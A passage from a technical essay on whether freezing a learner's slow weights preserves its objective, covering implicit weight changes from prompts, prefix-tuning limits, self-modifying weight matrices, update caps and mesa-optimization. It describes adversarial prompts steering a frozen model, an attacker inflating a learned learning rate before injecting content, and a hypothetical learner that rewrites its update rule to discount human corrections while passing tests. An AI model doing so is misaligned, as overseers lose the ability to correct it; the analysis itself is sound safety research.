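$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (W + \Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

as required. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the implicit change has size 2 and the frozen matrix only about 1.41. The theorem puts no ceiling on the size of the change, so a context can outweigh the matrix it acts on.

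The change depends on the query. Suppose another query has attention output $(0, 1)$ without the same context and $(0, 3)$ with it. The $\Delta W$ above leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged, so this query needs a different matrix, with a 2 in the bottom right corner. The hardware never computes $\Delta W$, and once someone deletes the context, $W$ acts on the original attention output again. But if the system keeps the context in permanent memory, the effect can return with every query.

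Freezing does impose one real restriction here. The changed matrix can be written as

$$W + \Delta W = W\left(I + \frac{\delta A\, A^{\top}}{\lVert A \rVert^2}\right)$$

so everything the context contributes still passes through $W$. If $W$ sends some direction to zero, no context can restore it at that point in the network. An adapter on $W$ could.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output, also require a change to a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues compared the two computations in a ten-layer Transformer with skip connections, trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and again finds a rank-one weight change, but leaves analysing models trained on language to later work.

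The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it does not by itself show that the model learns anything useful. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the token-by-token changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. They get a stronger result for a linear-attention layer with specially chosen weights. Reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect in that layer as one gradient step on squared error, which makes it another case of fixed-weight learning, this time inside a component of a Transformer.

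They then looked for a single change to replace a context across many queries. In a one-layer Transformer, they fitted one matrix to as many as 100 sample queries. With more samples, the matrix came closer to reproducing the effect of the full context on queries outside the sample. Adding that matrix to $W$ would consolidate it into the slowest level, which the freeze forbids. But a system could store the matrix separately as fast state and use the sum of the two whenever it runs, which would give the same output while keeping $W$ frozen.

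### What a prefix cannot change

The theorems so far show how much the fast state can do. The best-known result on its limits concerns prefix-tuning, which places trainable vectors in front of the input at every attention layer of a frozen Transformer. Soft prompts are trainable vectors at the input layer only. Prefixes are at least as powerful as soft prompts and ordinary text prompts, so limits on prefixes apply to both. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that every soft prompt equals some prefix when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The proof fails for encoders with two or more layers in which tokens can also attend to later ones.

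Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to input token $j$, and let one prefix vector $p$ take a share $\rho_i$. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that the new attention shares and the new output $t'_i$ are

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\rho_i)A_{ij}, \quad t'_i = \rho_i W_V p + (1-\rho_i)\,t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the old output and $W_V$ the frozen value matrix. The prefix shrinks all attention to the input by the same factor and pulls the output towards a fixed vector. If two input tokens had shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the prefix takes 0.9, they are left with 0.08 and 0.02. The ratio is still four to one, but 90 per cent of the output now comes from the prefix. A prefix cannot redirect attention within the input at that layer, though it can drown out what the attention finds.

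Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small Transformers. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order reached 91 per cent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent, while training a prefix instead gave zero. When the original training had included four tasks, a prefix could make the model perform any one of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix produced a combination of tasks that was not in the original training, sorting and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy. But a prefix failed at counting how often each digit appears, which needed new skills. A rank-one adapter on a four-layer model learned the counting task to 92 per cent, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored zero.

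In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained on many tasks as approximately a Bayesian predictor over those tasks, with the prompt as evidence about the current one. If training covered only coins that land heads 30 or 70 per cent of the time, the ideal predictor's estimate stays between those figures whatever flips it observes. Making it expect heads 90 per cent of the time would require changing the weights, because no prompt can do so.

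These limits keep a model from acquiring new skills through its context, but they do much less to protect its objective, because a prompt may only need to select behaviour that the model already has. Suppose a frozen predictor assigns an unwanted objective a prior probability of one in a thousand. Ten independent pieces of text, each twice as likely under that objective as under the intended one, raise the probability to about 50 per cent without changing the prior. Petrov and colleagues read the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current alignment methods mask undesirable skills without removing them.

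The restriction on attention also applies only within a single layer. The shifted output of one layer changes the input to the next, which can change the attention pattern there. Petrov and colleagues found that these later effects are still narrower than those of retraining, at least in a simplified two-layer calculation, and they caution that most of their experiments used toy problems. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions their view that fixed attention explains the poor performance of prefixes in larger models. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models significantly and still performed badly. The algebra still holds, since it concerns the ratios between input tokens within one layer, but how much the restriction matters in practice is uncertain.

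### Why a prefix can still be universal

A few months after publishing these limits, Petrov, Torr and Bibi seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Their paper *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proved that, with the right prefix, a single frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere.

The construction gives each prefix vector a location on the sphere and a value. An input attends most to the prefix vectors nearest to it, so the output is close to their values. With enough vectors, the prefix becomes a lookup table for the desired function, and the attention head interpolates between entries.

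This is compatible with the earlier limits. The input here is a single token, so there is no attention between input tokens to rearrange. A long prefix can pull the output in many directions, and the input determines which prefix vector gets the most attention, so the "bias" of the earlier paper can itself be a function of the input. The frozen weights also have a special form, which Petrov and colleagues describe as "constructed rather than trained". Their earlier theorem holds for every set of weights, while the universality theorem requires only that one suitable set exists.

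The prefix may have to be extremely long. For a sphere of dimension $m \ge 8$, the length that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. When $m = 8$, this is $\varepsilon^{-378}$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about $6 \times 10^{113}$. The bound is only a sufficient length, so a shorter prefix may work, but the theorem does not show that a prefix of practical length would.

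*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that, for any function in a broad class of continuous functions, a soft prompt almost surely exists that makes a single untrained attention layer with random weights approximate it. The prompt makes the layer imitate a standard statistical method that averages known values near the query. This result makes it less likely that universality depends on weights that training would rarely produce. The error bound is also much milder. For a smooth enough function of ten underlying variables, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors. But the query is again a single token, and Hsu and Lai compute the prompt by solving equations that contain the frozen weights. Such a prompt could be stored in a memory that accepts arbitrary vectors, but not entered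 in an ordinary chat window, which accepts only text.

A text prompt gives much less control over a frozen network than a trainable vector does. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign one output token to each possible input token, but one-token text prompts can select at most $V$ of them. With three tokens, they can select at most 3 of the 27 assignments. Petrov and colleagues show that a single trainable vector can select any of the $V^V$ assignments in a suitably designed Transformer.

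*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to longer text prompts. If prompt length is capped at a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, there are sets of queries for which no Transformer can produce every possible assignment of answers to a given accuracy. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely let a model succeed where it fails without them, while prompts much longer than the task tend to make the model give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. This last effect limits useful learning, and it is also a way to lose control of a system whose memory keeps growing, because the stored text can come to determine the answer regardless of what the user asks.

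By contrast, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite-size Transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The proof again uses a Transformer designed for the purpose, and it does not apply Yu and colleagues' cap on the prompt.

### What an actual update rule can reach

Most of these existence proofs assume that the fast state can be chosen freely. A deployed system can only reach a state by applying its own update rule to the inputs it receives, starting from its initial state. In the scalar memory of the previous section, for example, a stored value of −2 would reverse the output, but if writes are weak enough, no sequence of bounded inputs can bring the memory to −2.

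Language models have no comparable bound so far. Zeng and Lee obtain their adapters by inverting matrices, and Hsu and Lai calculate their prompts with full knowledge of the weights. A faster level that instead takes gradient steps on incoming text may never come near those adapters or prompts. Even a deliberate search can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a text prompt of limited length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Auditors face the same difficulty, because confirming that no harmful prompt exists is the same problem with the answer reversed. But this is a worst-case result, and many cases may still be easy, so an attacker may find a harmful prompt quickly in a particular model.

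Ordinary data narrow the range further, but they also cause unplanned changes. A fast state learned from a few conversations may fit them without carrying over to others. For text prompts, Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for good results on those examples to carry over to new ones. A long memory tuned on few examples could therefore pass tests on those examples but behave differently elsewhere.

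A theorem useful to the proposal would take a trained model and a particular update rule, and bound the system's behaviour over every history it could encounter in deployment. None of the results here does this for a language model. Developers therefore have to rely on measurements, and experiments have shown that small adapters and ordinary context can change how trained models behave.

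## Learners that rewrite their own update rule

Any bound on what a deployed system can do has to start from its update rule. In linear attention, the slow weights determine that rule, so an auditor who has the frozen projections knows how any future token will change the memory. Some designs move the projections into the fast state, so earlier inputs change how the system learns from later ones.

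An ordinary fast memory follows $s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t; \theta)$, and the slow weights $\theta$ enter at every step. In a fully self-modifying layer, training sets only the starting state:

$$s_0 = \theta, \quad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t)$$

The layer is still a fixed function of its history, and a reset still restores the version developers tested. Between resets, however, $\theta$ affects the layer only through what remains of $s_0$.

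### One matrix that generates its own updates

The idea is more than thirty years old. Ordinary networks change their weights by a hand-written algorithm such as gradient descent. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, showed that a network can in principle run and improve its own weight-change algorithm. In a companion paper, Schmidhuber (1993) described special input and output units that let the network receive its own errors as input and change any of its weights, including the weights that produce the changes.

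That network addressed its weights one at a time. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced this with the keys and values of linear attention. At each step, a single matrix $W$ multiplies the input and produces an output $y$, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a number $\beta$:

$$(y_t, k_t, q_t, \beta_t) = W_{t-1}\,S(x_t)$$

$S$ rescales a vector so that its entries are positive and sum to one. The same matrix then looks up what it currently returns for the key and for the query:

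$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,S(k_t), \quad v_t = W_{t-1}\,S(q_t)$$

Finally, it changes itself by the delta rule, moving its response to the key towards its response to the query:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,S(k_t)^{\top}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\beta_t$ into a learning rate between 0 and 1. Both lookups return a full set of entries, including those that generate future keys, queries and learning rates, so one write can change how the matrix makes the next one.

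An idealised matrix with two columns shows the effect. The key always picks out the first column and the query the second, so each write moves the first column towards the second. The output entries start at $+1$ and $-1$, the $\beta$ entries start at 0 and 2, and every input reads the first column. The first write uses a rate of 0.5 and takes the output from $+1$ to 0. It also raises the first $\beta$ from 0 to 1, so the second write uses a rate of 0.73. The third uses 0.85. After three writes the output is $-0.96$, compared with $-0.75$ if the rate had stayed at 0.5.

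Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$. After training, only $W_0$ and the form of the equations stay fixed in this layer. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix to train continual learners, describes $W_0$ as encoding a "seed" algorithm for self-modification.

A second network can rewrite the slow weights that control a fast memory, and a third can rewrite the second, but the last network in such a chain always has fixed weights. Irie and colleagues set out to remove this fixed top level by replacing the chain with one layer whose weight matrix modifies itself. Their design therefore lacks the level that the freeze proposal relies on.

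In the image tasks, the matrix replaced only the attention layers of a Transformer, and the feed-forward blocks and image-processing layers stayed fixed after training. Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the self-modifications will preserve the objective the matrix was trained for in the long run. Their experiments measured classification accuracy and game scores, so they do not show how often the objective would change.

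### Separate memories in Hope

Behrouz and colleagues built the language-model architecture Hope to demonstrate Nested Learning. Hope places a module called self-modifying Titans in front of the continuum memory system. (Titans was an earlier design with a memory that learns by gradient steps while the model reads.) The module divides the work of the self-referential matrix among several memories.

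For each token $x_t$, four memories generate a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a learning rate $\eta_t$ and a retention factor $\alpha_t$. A fifth memory stores the content and produces the output when the module reads it with a query. Every memory $M$ then makes its own target by processing the shared value:

$$\hat v_t = M_{t-1}(v_t)$$

It takes a step towards returning that target for the key $k_t$. If the memory is a single matrix and its inner objective is squared error, the update is

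$$M_t = M_{t-1}(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) - \eta_t\,(M_{t-1}k_t - \hat v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The memories for the learning rate and the retention factor follow this rule too. They help decide how strongly the system rewrites them.

Training fixes the initial value of every memory. Behrouz and colleagues describe the query projection $W_q$ as the only projection that does not adapt. Their equations are less clear, because they list a query memory among those the update rule applies to, although the query comes from $W_q$. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the module to images, follows the written description and uses five changing memories and a static query projection.

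The table compares both designs with DeltaNet, a linear-attention memory that uses the delta rule with fixed slow weights. It shows which parts can change between resets, following the text on $W_q$.

| What the part supplies | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix | Self-modifying Titans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Projection for keys | Static | Changes | Changes |
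| Source of values | Static | Changes | Changes |
| Learning rate | Static projection | Changes | Changes |
| Retention factor | None | None | Changes |
| Query for reading the output | Static | None; the input reads the matrix | Static |

The static entries make a DeltaNet layer easier to analyse, but they don't determine what a whole network will learn. The results on fixed-weight learning don't rule out a learner that is stored in a network's activations and changes its own rule. With static projections, an auditor can at least see exactly how each layer turns its input into a write.

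In practice, Hope divides the text into chunks so that it can process many tokens in parallel. It computes the keys, values and rates for each chunk from the memories as they stood at the start of that chunk. The experiments used one chunk size for the content memory and another for all the other memories. The update rule can therefore change more slowly than the content, but it remains part of the fast state.

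### How long a frozen starting value matters

Retention below one makes the starting value fade everywhere in a memory. With a constant factor of 0.99, the share of the initial value left after 500 updates is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7 per cent. At one update per token, that takes about a page of text. With a factor of 0.9999, the same fading would take about 50,000 tokens. Freezing the slow weights does not tell developers which of these to expect, because the memory that generates the retention factor is itself changing.

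The delta rule without a retention factor fades the starting value more selectively. A write with learning rate $\eta$ and a key of length one multiplies the old content in the key's direction by $1-\eta$ and does not change the content in perpendicular directions. At a rate of 0.5, ten writes to the same key leave $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent, of the old content in that direction. A safeguard stored during training could therefore survive a long deployment if its key is rarely used, but would disappear quickly if its key is common.

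The figure of 0.1 per cent assumes keys of length one, and the self-referential matrix can forget more slowly than that. Irie and colleagues observed learning rates between 0.50 and 0.65 in their game-playing agents, but their keys have positive entries that sum to one, so a key has length one only if a single entry holds all the weight. A key spread evenly over 16 entries has a squared length of 1/16. Each write at a rate of 0.5 then removes only about 3 per cent of what is stored in that key's direction, and 73 per cent remains after ten writes.

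These sums track only the old content that each update carries over directly. In a self-modifying memory, the new content comes from the memory too. Substituting the lookups into the self-referential update gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[I + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\bigl(S(q_t) - S(k_t)\bigr)\,S(k_t)^{\top}\right]$$

so after any number of steps, the current matrix is $W_0$ multiplied on the right by a product of matrices that depend on the inputs. The matrix version of self-modifying Titans has the same form. (Hope's memories are actually two-layer networks with a skip connection, for which neither this result nor the exact decay figures hold.)

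Freezing $W_0$ therefore imposes one permanent restriction. If a row of $W_0$ contains only zeros, it stays zero whatever the history, and the layer can never produce the corresponding output. Prompts are restricted in a similar way, because they can affect a feed-forward layer only through its frozen matrix $W$. The restriction from freezing $W_0$ does little to protect an objective when $W_0$ already contains both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. In the two-column example, three writes almost erased the first column's own content and replaced it with content from the second column, which was also part of $W_0$.

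A frozen block that the system reads at every step cannot fade in this way. The scalar memory from the earlier section makes the difference easy to measure. With a frozen contribution of $+1$ at every step, a retention factor of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.05, a constant input of $-1$ could never bring the total below 0.5. Now remove the frozen contribution and give the memory a starting value of $+1$ instead. After $n$ steps its value is

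$$m_n = 0.9^n - 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

which turns negative at step 11. The writes are equally weak in both systems, and both start with an output of $+1$. Only the first system keeps adding the frozen part back in.

The query projection $W_q$ in self-modifying Titans is static, so it always produces the same query for a given input vector. But the content memory that receives the query keeps changing, so the same query can return different outputs over time. Freezing $W_q$ therefore provides less protection than a frozen contribution to the output would.

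A reset restores the whole starting value, but frequent resets can remove the benefit of learning. In Irie and colleagues' game experiments, changes to the matrix normally lasted until the end of an episode, and the learner scored 20.0 on unseen levels. A version trained and tested with a reset every 50 steps scored 16.1, close to the 15.3 of a version with no self-modification.

### Controlling the size of the updates

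Self-generated updates can also make a memory unstable, because a larger memory can generate larger updates. Peng and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a general-purpose image network from the Hope module. For matrix memories, they rewrite the update as

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[\alpha_t I - \eta_t\,(k_t + \delta_t)\,k_t^{\top}\right], \quad \delta_t = k_t - v_t$$

If $\eta_t\,\lVert k_t\rVert\,\lVert k_t + \delta_t\rVert$ exceeds $1 + \alpha_t$, the matrix in brackets stretches at least one direction. For example, if the key has length one, the value is its negative, the retention factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.7, then the factor in the key's direction is $0.9 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.2$. One update reverses the memory's response to that key and makes it 20 per cent larger. Ten such updates would make it about six times as large.

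Their remedy puts two limits on the learning rate. A soft cap holds it below roughly $(1-\alpha_t)/\lVert\delta_t\rVert$, so the mismatch between key and value can add no more than retention takes away. A second limit, $2\alpha_t/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, keeps the remaining part of the update from stretching the memory. In the example, the cap cuts the rate from 0.7 to 0.05, and the factor becomes 0.75. Peng and colleagues prove that under both limits no memory's overall size can grow from one token to the next. (For updates in chunks, the proof compares the size with that at the start of the chunk.)

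In the experiments, the network's calculations diverged early in training without the soft cap. Removing the second limit left accuracy at 82.3 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, probably because that limit almost never took effect.

A memory that cannot grow can still change its behaviour. When key and value coincide, $\delta_t$ is zero and the soft cap hardly applies. With a retention factor of 0.9, the second limit then allows a learning rate of up to 1.8. The factor in the key's direction can therefore fall to $0.9 - 1.8 = -0.9$, and a single write would turn a stored response of $+1$ into $-0.9$. The trained networks rarely took steps that large, but the proof doesn't exclude them.

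The control also makes long deployments difficult, because each update multiplies the existing memory by a matrix that shrinks it, and no independent source adds new content. If the retention factor stays clearly below one, a memory that is never reset will gradually empty. VisionHOPE's tests avoid this problem because its memory restarts from learned values with each image, but a system meant to accumulate knowledge for months could not avoid it that way.

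### A gate that learns from what it filters

Behrouz sees the learned learning rate as a partial defence against misleading input. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said that noise or an adversarial example can register as very surprising in a memory and so produce a large gradient. A learning rate that depends on the input can reduce the write when the surprising item is irrelevant. He conceded that such methods are not very effective in a severely adversarial environment, where he would rely mainly on the filter between levels.

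One weakness is that a useful new fact can be as surprising as a false one. Self-modification adds another, because the memory that sets the learning rate also learns from the incoming text. An attacker could first supply text that raises the learning rate and then supply the content to be learned. The two-column matrix's learning rate rose similarly without an attacker, from 0.5 to 0.85 in two writes. Earlier text could not retrain a frozen gate, though the gate could still make mistakes.

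A learner that rewrites its own update rule can stop responding to legitimate corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. If it changes its update rule to give corrections less and less weight, it can keep improving at its task and pass familiar tests while people lose the ability to correct it. Checks on current behaviour could miss this failure.

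They also argue in their position paper that general learning guarantees survive self-modification only if the family of models the system can reach stays "uniformly capacity-bounded". Capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Under these guarantees, a model that learns from enough examples will perform about as well on new examples as on those it learned from, whatever the source of the data. The number of examples needed grows with capacity. If a system can keep increasing its capacity, no fixed number of corrections is certain to be enough, because the system may fit them as isolated exceptions without changing its general behaviour.

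A self-referential matrix of fixed size, with numbers of limited precision, automatically meets the capacity condition because it has finitely many possible states. Since a system that can add adapters or memory modules without limit does not, freezing the slow weights must be combined with a rule about what the system may add. Even with that rule, the bound only concerns whether the system can learn from corrections. The system can still learn the wrong objective, as in the example of the two-column matrix, which reverses its output without ever growing.

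Wang and colleagues offer only slight evidence, as they acknowledge. They take the capacity result from their own earlier theoretical work and add a toy experiment on synthetic data. A classifier that stopped training at a set budget reached 91.7 per cent accuracy, and one that continued to 2.4 times that budget reached almost the same, 91.5 per cent. The gap between test and training losses was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second, but the reported uncertainty on each gap is more than 0.03, which is larger than the difference between them. The experiment does not test the capacity result, because the model's size never changed and neither classifier rewrote its update rule.

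Their practical proposal is easier to apply. A system should accept a change to itself only if it stays useful and can still learn from correction, and the check must sit outside anything the system can edit. The step-size control in VisionHOPE is a modest example, in which the memories produce a learning rate and a fixed formula limits it at every step. Developers who freeze a self-modifying learner should therefore freeze such limits along with the starting values. They would also need separate limits on changes to the objective, because a bound on the size of updates does not cover those.

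Designers could also leave the update rule in the slow weights. On unseen game levels, DeltaNet scored 18.6 and the self-referential matrix scored 20.0, each with a spread of almost two points. When Peng and colleagues kept the projections and learning dynamics fixed within each image and let only the content memory change, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 81.7 per cent. Self-modification had a clearer advantage when Irie and colleagues switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through a sequence. Accuracy on the photographs was 53.3 per cent with the self-referential matrix and 50.4 per cent with DeltaNet. Longer deployments are likely to involve more such changes, so these short tests may understate how much a fixed update rule would reduce performance.

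## Whether training puts the intended objective into the frozen weights

If developers keep the update rule in the slow weights, cap the size of every write, and freeze both the weights and the cap, the frozen level preserves exactly what training put into it. That may not be the objective the developers intended, because training selects weights by their outer loss on a particular body of data, and very different weights can have the same loss.

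### Base objective and mesa-objective

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They use "optimizer" much as Byrnes does, for a system that does its own searching, but require the system to represent its objective explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. In machine learning, gradient descent usually does the searching, and the criterion it uses to select a model is the base objective. If the selected model is itself an optimizer (a mesa-optimizer), the criterion it uses to select its own outputs is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

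Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If its mesa-objective still agrees with the base objective, the agent goes to a blue door, and it is robustly aligned if the two also agree in other situations. If it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agreed on the training data but do not agree in general. The agent may navigate equally well in either case.

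In the freeze proposal, the outer loss is the base objective. Fixing this loss can help keep the mesa-objective in line with it only if the system continues to learn from it after deployment. The outer loss may also differ from what the developers want, since predicting the next token is rarely their final aim. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment problem" for the task of closing that gap, and "inner alignment problem" for the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A freeze makes whatever remains of both gaps permanent.

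A model's behaviour can look goal-directed even if the model is not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define a model's behavioral objective as the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Experiments that observe only behaviour provide evidence about this objective, but they cannot show whether the slow weights contain an explicit goal that an auditor could find.

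### A formula whose content training supplies

Designers usually write down the inner objective of a multi-timescale learner, so it looks easier to check than a mesa-objective. Behrouz and colleagues treat even ordinary attention as the solution to a regression objective on tokens. But a key-value loss, like the one in the layers of Sun and colleagues, requires only that the memory return the right value for each key, and the meaning of those keys and values depends on the trained projections.

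The maze example shows how much this leaves open. Describe each object by two numbers, $d = 1$ if it is a door and $r = 1$ if it is red, and let the value that the memory stores be

$$v = w_d\,d + w_r\,r$$

In training, $d$ and $r$ are always equal, so the outer loss depends only on the sum $w_d + w_r$. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays fixed. Suppose the loss is lowest when the sum is 1. A run that starts at $(0.3, -0.1)$ ends at $(0.7, 0.3)$, while a run that starts at $(-0.3, 0.5)$ ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$. On every training example, the two systems have the same inner objective and the same outer loss. After deployment, the first system's value is 0.7 for a blue door and 0.3 for a red object that is not a door, while the second system's values are 0.1 and 0.9. The random starting weights determined which feature mattered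 more, and freezing the weights would preserve that.

Watching the inner loss would not reveal the difference, because each memory can learn to return its own values perfectly. An auditor could find it in this example by reading $w_d$ and $w_r$, but only because the inputs have labels. In a real network, the input to a memory is a long vector of unlabelled activations. The entries of the projections do not have a fixed meaning either. If $R$ is a rotation, then replacing every key $k$ by $Rk$ and every query $q$ by $Rq$ turns a linear-attention memory $M$ that starts at zero into $MR^{\top}$, and the output stays the same:

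$$M R^{\top} R\,q = M q$$

Infinitely many projections therefore give the same behaviour. To know what the memory stores, an auditor has to work out what the activations represent.

Even small learners are hard to read in this way. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber plotted how the weights of their self-modifying image classifiers changed during learning, and found the learned procedures very hard to interpret. For a model with two self-referential layers, they had 128 matrices to follow over time.

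Reading every memory correctly would still not show what objective the whole system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself when it performs optimization, not a part inside it. Its mesa-objective could involve many layers and need not resemble the regression loss written into any of them.

### Rewarding a learner for keeping old tasks

If developers want the slow weights to have a certain property, they can put it into the outer loss. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber did this for memory of old tasks. Their learner reads labelled images from task A and then from task B, changing its self-referential matrices as it goes. Let $W_A$ be its state after the first task and $W_{A,B}$ its state after both. The outer loss for one such sequence is

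$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) - \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{A,B}) - \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{A,B})$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are new test images and $y_A$ and $y_B$ their correct labels. The last term rewards the learner for still answering questions about task A after learning task B. After this outer training, the learner adapts only by modifying its own fast state, so the set-up is close to the proposed freeze.

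The retention term greatly reduced forgetting. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber trained learners on handwritten characters and photographs, with five classes per task and 15 examples per class. Without the term, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20 per cent, the level of guessing, after the learner was trained on the second. The forgetting developed during outer training. In one run, the learner retained the first kind of task until around step 2,800, when it became able to learn the second kind, and after that its retention worsened. An update rule that ignores old tasks is apparently easier for gradient descent to find than one that preserves them.

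Ordinary training may not produce a stable objective as a by-product. Next-token prediction has no explicit term for keeping an objective intact through later learning. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber suggest that large collections of text may naturally reward some retention, but they did not test this.

They also tested the frozen learners on sequences of up to four tasks from datasets not used in training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task and on the newest one.

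| Tasks learned, in order | Task tested | No retention term | Trained on two tasks | Trained on three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | First | 71.1 | 75.4 | 89.7 |
| Then photographs | First | 43.7 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| | Newest | 49.4 | 50.8 | 52.9 |
| Then digits 5–9 | First | 26.5 | 64.5 | 82.2 |
| | Newest | 56.5 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| Then clothing | First | 24.6 | 64.3 | 78.9 |
| | Newest | 36.1 | 31.2 | 30.1 |

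Both learners with the retention term kept much of the first task, even in sequences longer than those they trained on. They were much worse at learning new tasks late in a sequence. The learner trained on two tasks reached 54.8 per cent on clothing when that was the only task, but 31.2 per cent when it came fourth. This may be partly because all the tasks share the same five output labels, so similar images from different tasks interfere with each other. The results would also fit an update rule that learned to protect whichever task came first. Such a rule scores well on short sequences but is not quite what the developers wanted.

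Split-MNIST, a standard benchmark, divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the version where all tasks share two output labels, the learner trained on two-task sequences scored 72.2 per cent, and further training with a five-task loss raised this to 84.5. The learner's developers used digit images to choose which version of the retrained learner to keep. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods Chan suggested for protecting core beliefs, scored 58.9. When each digit had its own label, the retrained learner scored 84.3 and elastic weight consolidation scored 19.8, about the same as a system that retained only the last two digits. So a frozen, learned update rule can retain old knowledge better than a hand-written penalty on changing the weights.

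The advantage shrank as sequences grew. On two-class tasks made from handwritten characters, where guessing gives 50 per cent, accuracy was 92.3 per cent after five tasks, 82.0 after ten and 67.6 after twenty. The learner's margin over chance fell by more than half between five tasks and twenty. Training on longer sequences might help, but if developers test every task so far after each new one, the loss for $n$ tasks has $n(n+1)/2$ terms. Twenty tasks already need 210 terms, compared with 15 for five, and a deployed system might change subject thousands of times.

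Accuracy also fell when the data differed from those used in training. The further training that helped with digits used only handwritten characters, and it lowered accuracy on a five-task sequence of photographs from 65.3 to 55.8 per cent. Extra examples could also lower accuracy, even with correct labels. A learner whose update rule was trained with five examples per class and then frozen scored 74.6 per cent on the five-task digit test when given five per class, but 65.5 per cent when given 15.

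These experiments measured classification accuracy in small models, so they do not show whether a language model could retain an objective. They do suggest that developers could try replacing task A with tests of the intended behaviour and task B with a wide range of text the system might learn from. The outer loss would then penalise any decline in the intended behaviour after the system learned from that text. Judging by the classifiers, the behaviour would be retained most reliably after histories similar to those in training, and developers would need evidence about much longer ones.

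### An agent that followed its partner into penalties

Even when a loss rewards exactly what the developers want, training can produce something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent earned a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one, and it could observe the rewards it had just received. During training, a partner bot was sometimes present, which visited the spheres in the correct order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. An additional loss trained it to predict the partner's position, but it received no reward for following.

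This is learning within an episode with fixed weights. The agent stores the order of the spheres in its fast state and the method for finding that order in its slow weights. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere to visit next. They tested each type of partner with 100 random seeds, in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far below the 0 or 1 that it would usually have scored by doing nothing or moving at random.

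The agent still avoided obstacles and tracked its partner well, so it had kept its skills. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal. They call it goal misgeneralization when a system remains capable of the intended task but competently does something else. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, so the result concerns the agent's behavioral objective.

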